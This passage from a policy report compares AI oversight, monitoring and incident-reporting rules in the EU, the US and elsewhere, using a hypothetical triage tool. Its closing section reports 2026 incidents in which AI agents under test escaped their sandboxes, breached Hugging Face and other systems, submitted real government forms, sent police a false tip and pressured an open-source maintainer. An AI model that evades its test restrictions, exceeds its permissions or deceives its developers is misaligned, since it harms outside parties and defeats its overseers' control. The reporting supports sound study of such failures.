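Article 14, on human oversight, is the Act's closest counterpart to clause (b) of Principle 1.4. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate, understand its limits, notice odd behaviour and disregard or reverse an output. They must also be able to halt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Unlike the OECD's clause, Article 14 expressly gives this role to "natural persons". The Act also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's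 output. This may be the harder problem, because a nurse who has two minutes for each patient and has seen the tool rank 49 out of 50 correctly will rarely stop it.

Under Article 72, the provider must also run a post-market monitoring system that collects and analyses data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The Commission later proposed dropping the harmonised plan, according to a Council of the EU summary. Under the final text, a compromise, non-binding guidance and a template are due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for listed uses.

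It is less clear when the monitoring duty starts for AI in regulated products, because Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives August 2026, two years before the other high-risk duties. A company that already monitors its products under medical-device law can add the AI Act's elements to its existing plan, so it has little reason to wait.

Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on the results. A provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal stops a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching new customers. Recall covers systems that customers already have, and for software it can mean just disabling them.

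| Step | Provider (the company) | Deployer (the hospital) |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls |
| Oversight | Builds in or specifies ways to override and stop the tool | Assigns competent, trained staff with the authority to do so |
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses performance data under a written plan | Follows the instructions for monitoring and informs the provider where relevant |
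| Input data | Describes suitable data, when appropriate | Ensures that the data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Reason to act | The tool may break the Act | The tool may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions |
| Action | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it | Suspends use and alerts the provider and the authority |

The division is sensible, but the company knows how the tool works and the hospital knows what happened to the patients. The Act does not expressly require either of them to work out how often the rankings were wrong. The hospital's duty concerning input data arguably covers the new monitors, since the hospital chose them. A hospital that substantially modifies the tool, for example by retraining it in a way nobody planned for, takes on the legal duties of a provider. The original company is then no longer the provider of that version,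 but it still has to co-operate.

If neither of them acts, a national authority can investigate. If it finds that a system breaks the Act, it can order the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. The measure stands unless another member state or the Commission objects within three months. For AI in products, procedures under product law apply instead where they give equal protection.

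Under Article 82 of the Act, an authority can also demand action on a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still endangers people. This safeguard is important when providers set the thresholds their own systems must meet.

### How long a rise in errors can go unnoticed

Article 72 sets no error rate at which a company must act, so the monitoring plan needs an alarm. Suppose that staff check 1,000 of the triage tool's rankings every week, and that the tool normally gets 2 percent of them wrong. They should expect 20 errors a week, with some variation by chance. The standard deviation, which measures that variation, is:

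√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average goes off at 34 or more errors. If the tool has not changed, this will happen about once every 400 weeks, or eight years.

If new monitors push the error rate up to 3 percent, the average rises to 30 errors a week, still below the alarm threshold of 34. The weekly count reaches 34 only about one week in four, so detection takes about a month on average. During that month, the tool makes about 40 extra errors among the checked cases alone. The chance that the alarm still hasn't gone off after eight weeks is one in ten.

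The hospital could lower the alarm to 29 errors, two standard deviations above the expected number. That would catch the rise in about three weeks out of five, but it would also cause a false alarm about every seven months. It would probably be better to keep the weekly alarm for sudden failures and add a second alarm for the four-week total. At a 2 percent error rate, the hospital expects 80 errors in four weeks, and an alarm set three standard deviations higher would go off at 107. At 3 percent, this alarm would go off about nine times in ten, compared with about seven in ten for four weekly checks.

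Counting errors separately for each triage desk also helps. An overall error rate of 3 percent could mean that one desk, which handles a tenth of the patients, has risen to 12 percent while the others are still at 2 percent. Twelve errors in that desk's 100 checked cases, instead of the usual two, would stand out in the first week.

This monitoring requires correct answers to compare with the tool's rankings. At three minutes a case, checking 1,000 rankings takes 50 hours of a clinician's time every week. The clinician should preferably not see the tool's ranking first, because it could influence their judgement. The hospital could instead wait to see what happens to the patients, but a 30-day wait would double the average detection time to about two months. The hospital would also miss patients who went home and later fell ill elsewhere.

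A hospital that lacks correct answers to check the tool's outputs against can still look for signs of change. Average blood oxygen readings may have shifted since the new monitors arrived, or nurses may be overriding the tool more often. Either change is a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't show how often the tool is wrong.

### The US government's rules for its own AI

The US federal government applies a stricter stopping rule to itself than to private companies. Vought (2025) wrote as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office that oversees federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A triage tool in a federal veterans' hospital would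 very likely qualify.

The memorandum, known as M-25-21, requires agencies to:

- test the AI before deployment
- assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe
- let people affected by its decisions ask for a human review or appeal, when appropriate
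- collect feedback from users and the public

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The memorandum requires this even for a tool that works well if, for example, nobody has completed its impact assessment, whereas the AI Act requires a hospital to suspend a tool that may be dangerous. Under the memorandum, the fail-safe can operate without a person triggering it, because some safety mechanisms must act automatically.

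The rule has several exceptions. It does not cover national security systems or the intelligence agencies, and small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary. But no outside regulator has to agree, and the memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights.

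FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports the results soon after the deadline. Its reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their answers with their published inventories of AI uses.

| Agency | What it disclosed |
|---|---|
| Labor | One high-impact use; it said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| Veterans Affairs | Compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses; it retired four others or moved them back to development |
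| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring protocols unfinished and no completed independent review |
| State | Two high-impact uses, neither with details of an appeal process; it retired a third |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement; it reclassified another |
| Energy | Both deployed high-impact uses reclassified as not high-impact |
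| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | No updated inventory and no reply |

The deadline seems to have had some effect, since several agencies stopped or withdrew systems. But this is based on the agencies' own accounts, which do not always match the inventories. NASA told FedScoop that its high-impact use had proper guardrails, while its inventory listed unfinished work. The memorandum would require the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using its incomplete system or waive the missing practices, but FedScoop did not report that it had done either.

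Reclassifying a system also ends the duty to comply. The Energy Department's decision may well have been correct, since the two uses included Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, which is not usually used to decide anyone's rights. Still, an agency about to miss a deadline has an incentive to reclassify.

The only waiver FedScoop described, also at the Energy Department, excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the department did not classify the tool as high-impact. Homeland Security's silence is more worrying, because its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from photographs. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, under the previous administration's memorandum.

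### Approving updates in advance and testing in live markets

Repairing an AI system usually means changing it, so evidence from earlier tests may no longer apply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this through predetermined change control plans. It authorises planned changes as part of the first marketing application, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again each time (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024). The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

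Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the three parts of a plan: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their impact. The triage tool's plan might allow retraining whenever a hospital buys new monitors. The method might require a test on 3,000 fresh emergencies and forbid release if the new version misses more than 2 percent of them. The impact assessment would consider whether a version better for adults could be worse for children.

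If the company also wanted the tool to decide whom to send home, it would probably need a new application. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance explains when a modification still requires a new application. The EU's exemption for changes planned in the original conformity assessment works similarly, and the instructions for use must tell the hospital about such changes.

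These plans can get a repair to patients sooner because the company does not have to wait for another approval. But they cover only changes the manufacturer makes, so someone still has to notice that the hospital's new monitors have made the tool worse.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) takes a more informal approach. Under its AI Live Testing scheme, firms volunteer to test AI systems in real market conditions with the regulator's support. The first participants, announced in December 2025, included Monzo, NatWest and Santander. The firms remain responsible for complying with existing financial rules.

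Early contact of this kind could help with questions that those rules leave open. In *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, Nassr and Mueller (2026) report that many find it hard to explain how a "human in the loop" should work in practice, and that others struggle to decide what counts as fair enough. A regulator that watches several banks face the same problem can give better advice than one that reads their policies afterwards.

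Live tests, like the hospital, lack enough correct answers to check a system against. A bank that tests a lending model may wait a year or more to learn which borrowers fail to repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A trial of a few months can reveal crashes, complaints and strange decisions, but it provides little evidence of whether the model predicts defaults accurately.

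### What makes a system hard to stop

A service can become dangerous to switch off once people depend on it. After five years with the triage tool, a hospital may employ fewer triage nurses, some of whom may never have ranked patients without it. Fifteen working days would give 200 hospitals little time to replace the tool, even though that is a long time to keep using it if it is dangerous.

The AI Act addresses this mainly through planning. Before first using most listed high-risk systems, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must describe what they will do if the risks to people's rights become real. Critical infrastructure is exempt from this duty, although a power grid may be among the hardest systems to run without its software. The AI system's provider must also include measures for security of supply in its quality management. Neither rule requires the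 hospital to practise working without the tool, although that would be the most convincing evidence that it can.

In the United States, the OMB memorandum advises agencies to seek contract terms that prevent dependence on one vendor. But under its waiver rule, an agency that cannot manage without a system has a stronger case for keeping it.

A company that keeps a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) on its own servers can shut the model down for everyone. If the company has released the weights openly, it can delete its download page, but anyone who already has a copy can still run the model.

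Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but such a request cannot retrieve copies that other people have already downloaded. An authority could still order a known business in the EU to stop using a product built on the model. The EU recognised this difficulty in a recital to its 2026 amendments, which says that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released a system, including as open source, but the recital covers only the two new bans on sexual material. In general, the decision to publish an open model is effectively the last chance to stop it, so evaluation before release matters more for open models than for models that a company can switch off.

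AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, are hard to stop because their actions spread to other systems. Suppose an agent reads the triage rankings, books beds, orders scans and sends messages to the ambulance service. If a nurse presses "stop", the agent halts, but the scan orders remain in the radiology system and ambulances may already be on their way to another hospital. The ambulance service may also have its own agent, which keeps acting on the last message it received. Nassr and Mueller also point to the growing speed and volume of transactions in finance, which leave people less time to intervene.

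Under the AI Act, the "reasonably foreseeable misuse" that a provider must consider includes misuse arising from interaction with other AI systems, and post-market monitoring must analyse such interactions "where relevant". The stop procedure must leave the system in a safe state, which for this agent should mean more than stopping its messages. But these duties apply to each high-risk system separately, and the Act puts no one in charge of a joint shutdown when the agents belong to different organisations. The hospital would have to arrange that itself, by keeping a list of every account and permission its agent holds and agreeing with the ambulance service on who cancels what.

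## Defining a reportable incident and setting deadlines

Principle 1.4 does not require anyone to report a failure. Governments that want reports have to decide how bad an event must be before it counts, who must report it, and how soon. If an AI triage tool ranks a breathless patient too low but a nurse notices and moves him up the queue, most AI laws do not require anyone to tell an authority. The vendor may have 15 days to report the same mistake if the nurse misses it and the patient suffers brain damage.

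### The OECD's definitions

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's vocabulary, which separates actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

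| Term | OECD meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI hazard | Could plausibly lead to an AI incident | The tool ranks a patient with a broken wrist too low, and a nurse corrects it |
| Serious AI hazard | Could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or a disaster | The tool does the same to a patient with a heart attack, and a nurse corrects it |
| AI incident | Leads to harm | The patient with the broken wrist waits five hours in pain |
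| Serious AI incident | Leads to death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a serious violation of rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The patient with the heart attack waits and suffers lasting damage |
| AI disaster | A serious incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its capacity to cope | A faulty update misranks patients across a whole region during an epidemic |

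An AI system does not have to malfunction to cause an incident. The OECD's blog post *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who paid €830,000 to fraudsters who used deepfake videos to pose as Brad Pitt. The software did what the fraudsters wanted, but its use led to harm, so the case counts as an incident.

The OECD treats near misses as hazards, along with unsafe conditions in which nothing has happened yet. Dixon and Frase (2025) prefer to separate the two in *AI Incidents*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A self-driving car that runs a stop sign at an empty junction has had a near miss. A car with the same faulty software that has not yet reached a stop sign is only a hazard. The distinction helps legislators because a near miss happens at a particular time and can start a deadline, while an unsafe condition may exist for years before anyone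 recognises it.

Each jurisdiction decides what "serious" means. Perset and Aranda also allow smaller incidents to count together as a serious one. If the triage tool made 40 patients wait an extra hour each, a regulator could treat the delays as one serious incident even though no patient suffered serious harm.

### A common form with seven required answers

In 2025 the OECD added a common form for incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) took 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, its product recalls portal, its incident monitor, and the Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database. It kept the ten criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources, then added 19 to cover other essential details.

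| Dimension | Candidate criteria | Criteria kept |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata, such as title and date | 14 | 9 |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 |
| AI model | 15 | 3 |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 |
| Other information | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 88 | 29 |

The largest cuts were to the technical dimensions, where the 30 candidates on data, model and task became six. This makes the form easier for a patient or a journalist but less useful to an engineer looking for the cause of an incident.

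Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory. The person reporting must give a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, information about themselves, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisations that developed or deployed it are optional. The country is optional even though it was one of the ten criteria that most of the sources shared.

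Reports are hard to compare when they omit the date, product name or country. If a nurse and a vendor each report the same failure without a date or product name, a database may count it as two incidents. An analyst may also miss the common cause when hospitals in three countries report the same faulty product without naming it. Nobody can calculate a trend from undated reports, or compare countries when some reports leave the country out. The free-text description may contain these facts, but a reader would have to search for them and could not rely on finding them.

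Severity is mandatory but not very comparable either, since "serious" varies by jurisdiction. The form also lets people select more than one level.

The OECD asks for so little because it wants anyone to be able to report, and a patient may not know which software ranked him. But the vendor knows its product's name and version, and the hospital knows the date. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting systems to make more criteria mandatory, so a national authority could require the date and country from everyone and the product details from providers and deployers. Dixon and Frase's template for mandatory reporting goes further and includes the location, the start and end dates, and technical documents about the model and its data.

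### What the OECD's monitor counts

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) relies on news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The larger model then classifies the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label among them. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the summary and fill in details such as the country and the type of harm.

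The methodology page gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards the monitor records each day, about 10 and about 30. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor captures only some of what happens. It will never include a failure that a hospital settles privately, though it may include a celebrity deepfake within days.

Open submissions would help fill this gap, but they had not begun by early December 2026. The OECD had announced them with the 2025 framework and was still developing the process. It also plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities.

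In early December 2026 the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. That total includes more than accidents. The entries for 5 December include warnings about AI from the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and an investor in Anthropic, both apparently classed as hazards. Two entries for 4 December appear to describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. The monitor also labels a romance scam in Taiwan an incident, although bank staff and police stopped the 81-year-old target from sending any money. Under the OECD's own definitions, that looks more like a near miss, and so a hazard.

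The data are better suited to studying media attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A ministry could use the monitor to find cases worth investigating, but it could not conclude from a rise in the total that AI had become more dangerous.

### Binding duties compared

The binding rules differ in what triggers a report and who receives it. The table includes medical-device law because that law will often cover the triage tool.

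| Rule | Trigger | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Is the report published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Provider, to the authority where it happened, or to the AI Office for systems the Office supervises | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
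| EU Code of Practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident or serious cybersecurity breach involving the model | Signatory, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | No |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No; anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |
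| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Safety incident involving a frontier model | Large frontier developer, to the new state office | 72 hours | Not routinely |
| US crash-reporting order, June 2025 version | Crash soon after use of automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Manufacturer or operator, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for lesser crashes with automated driving | Yes, with some details withheld |
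| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No duty to report individual incidents; operators of advanced systems must monitor and respond to them | Operator, which submits the results of its safety measures to the science ministry | None for individual incidents | No |
| China, generative AI measures | Discovery of illegal content | Service provider, to the relevant authorities | No number of hours or days | No |
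| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Cybersecurity incident above a set level of gravity | Network operator, usually to the provincial cyberspace authority | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | No |
| EU medical-device law | Serious incident, including one that might have caused serious harm | Manufacturer, to the national device authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unanticipated serious decline in health; 2 for a serious threat to public health | Not routinely |
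| US medical-device law | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurs | Manufacturer, to the FDA | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is necessary | Yes, with some details withheld |

The deadlines start at different points. Article 73 counts from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, and California counts from when the developer discovers it. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A short deadline is less useful if the company largely controls when it starts, since a company that investigated for three weeks before determining that an incident had occurred could report later than one with a 15-day limit.

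The triggers differ even more. If someone steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is physically hurt, the EU's code calls for a report within five days. California's law covers such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. But California also requires a report, even if no one is harmed, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

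Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". The specific deadlines in days are set in the code of practice, not the Act. The European Commission published a reporting template for these providers in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

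### When the EU considers an incident serious

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but it did not clearly postpone Article 73. Since the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, the first reports are probably due when those rules begin to apply.

The Commission's guidance on the article is also unsettled. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. At the end of May 2026 the consultation page still offered only the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

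The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets serious harm to health fairly broadly, to include a hospital stay, a longer stay than planned, and temporary impairment of a bodily function. It also counts indirect harm. In one example, which is close to the triage case, a system wrongly classes a patient as low-risk, and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify.

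The draft excludes harm caused by "wrong, unexpected use" and unexpected errors by users. This exclusion could become the main point of dispute after a triage failure. The vendor might argue that the nurse should have overruled the tool, and the hospital might reply that a busy nurse's trust in it was foreseeable.

The draft covers fewer infringements of fundamental rights than the Act's wording does. The Act's definition includes any infringement of EU laws that protect these rights, serious or not. The Commission would require reports only of infringements that interfere significantly with rights on a large scale, such as recruitment software that excludes people of one ethnicity. An unfair loan refusal to one applicant would probably not qualify, although the draft elsewhere uses such a refusal as an example of indirect harm.

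To be reportable, harm to property should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. A disruption of critical infrastructure must be irreversible, for example because it destroys equipment that cannot readily be replaced. A blackout that ends the next morning would usually not qualify, however many people it affected. If the company cannot yet tell whether the damage is permanent, it should file an initial report within two days.

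The two-day deadline will apply less often than it seems to. Article 73 requires a report only for violations of fundamental rights when another EU law imposes an equivalent reporting duty on a listed high-risk use. The Commission applies this exception to AI in electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure, because cybersecurity and resilience laws already cover those sectors. These laws can set shorter deadlines. The NIS2 Directive, an EU cybersecurity law, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

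### Counting the days after a triage failure

Suppose a company starts selling its triage tool in January 2028, after the EU's duties for listed uses have begun. In March a hospital connects new monitors that report blood oxygen differently. The tool ranks a man with pneumonia as non-urgent, and a nurse accepts the ranking. The man stops breathing after three hours in the waiting room and survives with brain damage. On Sunday 5 March the hospital identifies the ranking as a likely cause, and it tells the vendor at nine the next morning.

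The vendor could complete the seven mandatory OECD fields like this:

| Field | Answer |
|---|---|
| Title | Triage software ranked a patient with low blood oxygen as non-urgent |
| Description | After a change of monitors, the software misread blood oxygen. The patient waited three hours and stopped breathing. |
| Connection to the AI system | Contributing factor; overreliance |
| Submitter | Safety manager at the company that developed the software, with an email address |
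| Supporting material | The software's log and the monitor readings, without the patient's name |
| Severity | Serious incident |
| Type of harm | Physical |

This would be a complete report under the framework, but a hospital in another country could not tell whether it uses the same product unless the report also gave the product's name and version, which are optional.

The legal deadlines depend on whether the tool is a medical device and on where the hospital is. If the vendor learns of the incident on Monday 6 March, the last possible days are:

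| Situation | Report | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| EU, not a medical device | Vendor to the national authority under Article 73 | 21 March |
| The same, if the patient dies | Vendor to the national authority | 16 March, on a cautious reading |
| EU, medical device | Vendor to the device authority | 21 March, or 16 March if the decline in health was unanticipated |
| United States, medical device | Vendor to the FDA | 5 April, or 13 March if urgent action is necessary |
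| EU, a general-purpose model with systemic risk contributed | Model's provider to the AI Office under the code | 21 March, if it learns of its model's role on 6 March |

The frontier AI laws in California and New York would not require a report of this incident, because it was neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control. The American crash-reporting order would not apply either, and South Korea's Act would set no deadline for reporting a comparable incident there.

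Under the AI Act, the hospital must also immediately inform first the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority. The Commission's draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, so the call on Monday morning is in time. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the hospital takes over the provider's reporting duties.

For a medical device, Article 73 requires a report only if the failure infringed laws protecting fundamental rights. The vendor therefore reports the brain damage to the device authority and not to the AI authority, unless one body does both jobs. This spares the vendor a duplicate report, but the AI authority's records will be missing many of the worst medical failures unless the two bodies share data.

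The vendor should not wait until 21 March, because fifteen days is the outer limit and the first report may be incomplete. Before telling the authorities, a provider also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so if the vendor wants to send all its customers a corrected version on Tuesday, it should report on Monday.

The authority has seven days after receiving the report to take appropriate measures. If the vendor reported on the last day, those measures could come as late as 28 March. By then, the tool would have ranked another 4,400 patients at a hospital with 200 arrivals a day, unless the hospital or the vendor had already stopped it, as their other duties under the Act require.

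If an intruder had altered the blood oxygen readings, the hospital might also have to send a NIS2 early warning within 24 hours and notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach. The Commission has promised to explain how these duties fit with the AI Act.

### How wide the trigger should be

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that the Act takes a risk-based approach, yet defines a serious incident as harm that has already happened. If a nurse catches the pneumonia patient's wrong ranking before it causes harm, Article 73 requires no report. EU medical-device law also covers incidents that "might have led" to serious harm. The same near miss could therefore be reportable if the tool is a medical device, but not if it is only a high-risk AI system.

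Dixon and Frase argue that reporting should be mandatory for near misses and voluntary for hazards. Near misses resemble incidents in everything but the outcome, so they can reveal a new risk early. They also show what prevented the harm. If nurses catch 19 of every 20 dangerous rankings, a regulator that also collects near misses gets 20 reports for every one it would get if only cases of harm were reported. It might connect the errors to the new monitors in weeks instead of years.

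The Commission argues in its draft for a narrow trigger, because without a filter authorities would receive information about incidents that need no action. If the triage tool misranks 2 percent of a hospital's 200 daily arrivals, that hospital has 1,460 errors a year, and 200 such hospitals have 292,000. Reading a report on each error, at 15 minutes a report, would take 73,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 43 people, for one product in one country. Most of the errors would be harmless, and the dangerous ones would be easy to overlook among them.

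This is a strong argument against reporting every error, but a weaker one against reporting near misses that could have killed someone. Under the American crash-reporting order, companies already have five days to report serious crashes and send reports of lesser automated-driving crashes in monthly batches. A triage vendor could similarly report a near-fatal ranking within days and send monthly totals of other errors, broken down by software version and type of monitor.

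Companies also worry about liability. A patient's lawyer may use an early report as evidence, which gives the company a reason to investigate slowly and write vaguely. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that reporting a serious incident involving a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should help a little, but the facts in the report may still be damaging. The problem is milder with a duty to report near misses, because no patient has an injury to sue over.

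Authorities can have good reason to keep parts of a report confidential. Publishing a security flaw before the vendor has fixed it helps attackers, and a detailed account of a case may identify the patient. But if authorities publish nothing, other hospitals cannot learn from the failure. California's annual anonymised summaries protect companies well, but a hospital that needs to know about a fault in March gains little from a summary the following January. A short public notice listing the product, version and fault would be more useful, and product-safety authorities already issue such notices for recalls.

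*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and considers whether a regulator or another government agency should receive the reports. American aviation uses both. The Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules, while NASA, which cannot punish anyone, collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. People who report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A similar channel for AI would suit a nurse who sees a triage tool make the same mistake every week but whose hospital does not welcome such reports.

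## How the reporting rules handled the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, several companies' AI agents got out of their test environments and acted on other people's computer systems. Legislators had written most reporting laws with injuries and catastrophes in mind. The agents caused no reported injuries, so the companies largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

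Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had set up the tests without internet access or any channel between agents, and the agents got around both restrictions. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that had fewer safeguards than its public products.

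| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet during training | One internal OpenAI team |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing | OpenAI's security team, but not the full cause |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed login details and break into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
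| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role, having notified Hugging Face | Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report | Everyone |

NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face had suspected an AI agent from the start but for several days did not know whose it was. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for several internal systems. Once OpenAI realized its agents were responsible, it quickly told Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and repairs.

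OpenAI was much slower to understand its own warning signs. The managers who handled the July crash did not know what the other team had seen in May. They fixed the flaws they had found and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It also says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after the fact, when it already knew what to look for.

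### Visa applications and a false police tip

The Anthropic incidents involved government websites. One of its test models had to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that this happened once in May and 19 times in August. All 20 applications were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them when the episode came to light. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

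In July, during another test, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police found out in early October. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had targeted real people and organisations during the institute's own testing, and that one had tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. According to a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, that agent created fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project.

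Other disclosures were slower. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

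These delays had different causes. In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incident. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have changed little, because it would not have started before late September. In the Australian case, OpenAI knew about the incident but delayed reporting it while it finished investigating, so a deadline could have saved weeks.

### What each trigger caught

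California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. This was probably because no one was physically injured. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. A broader catastrophe trigger requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

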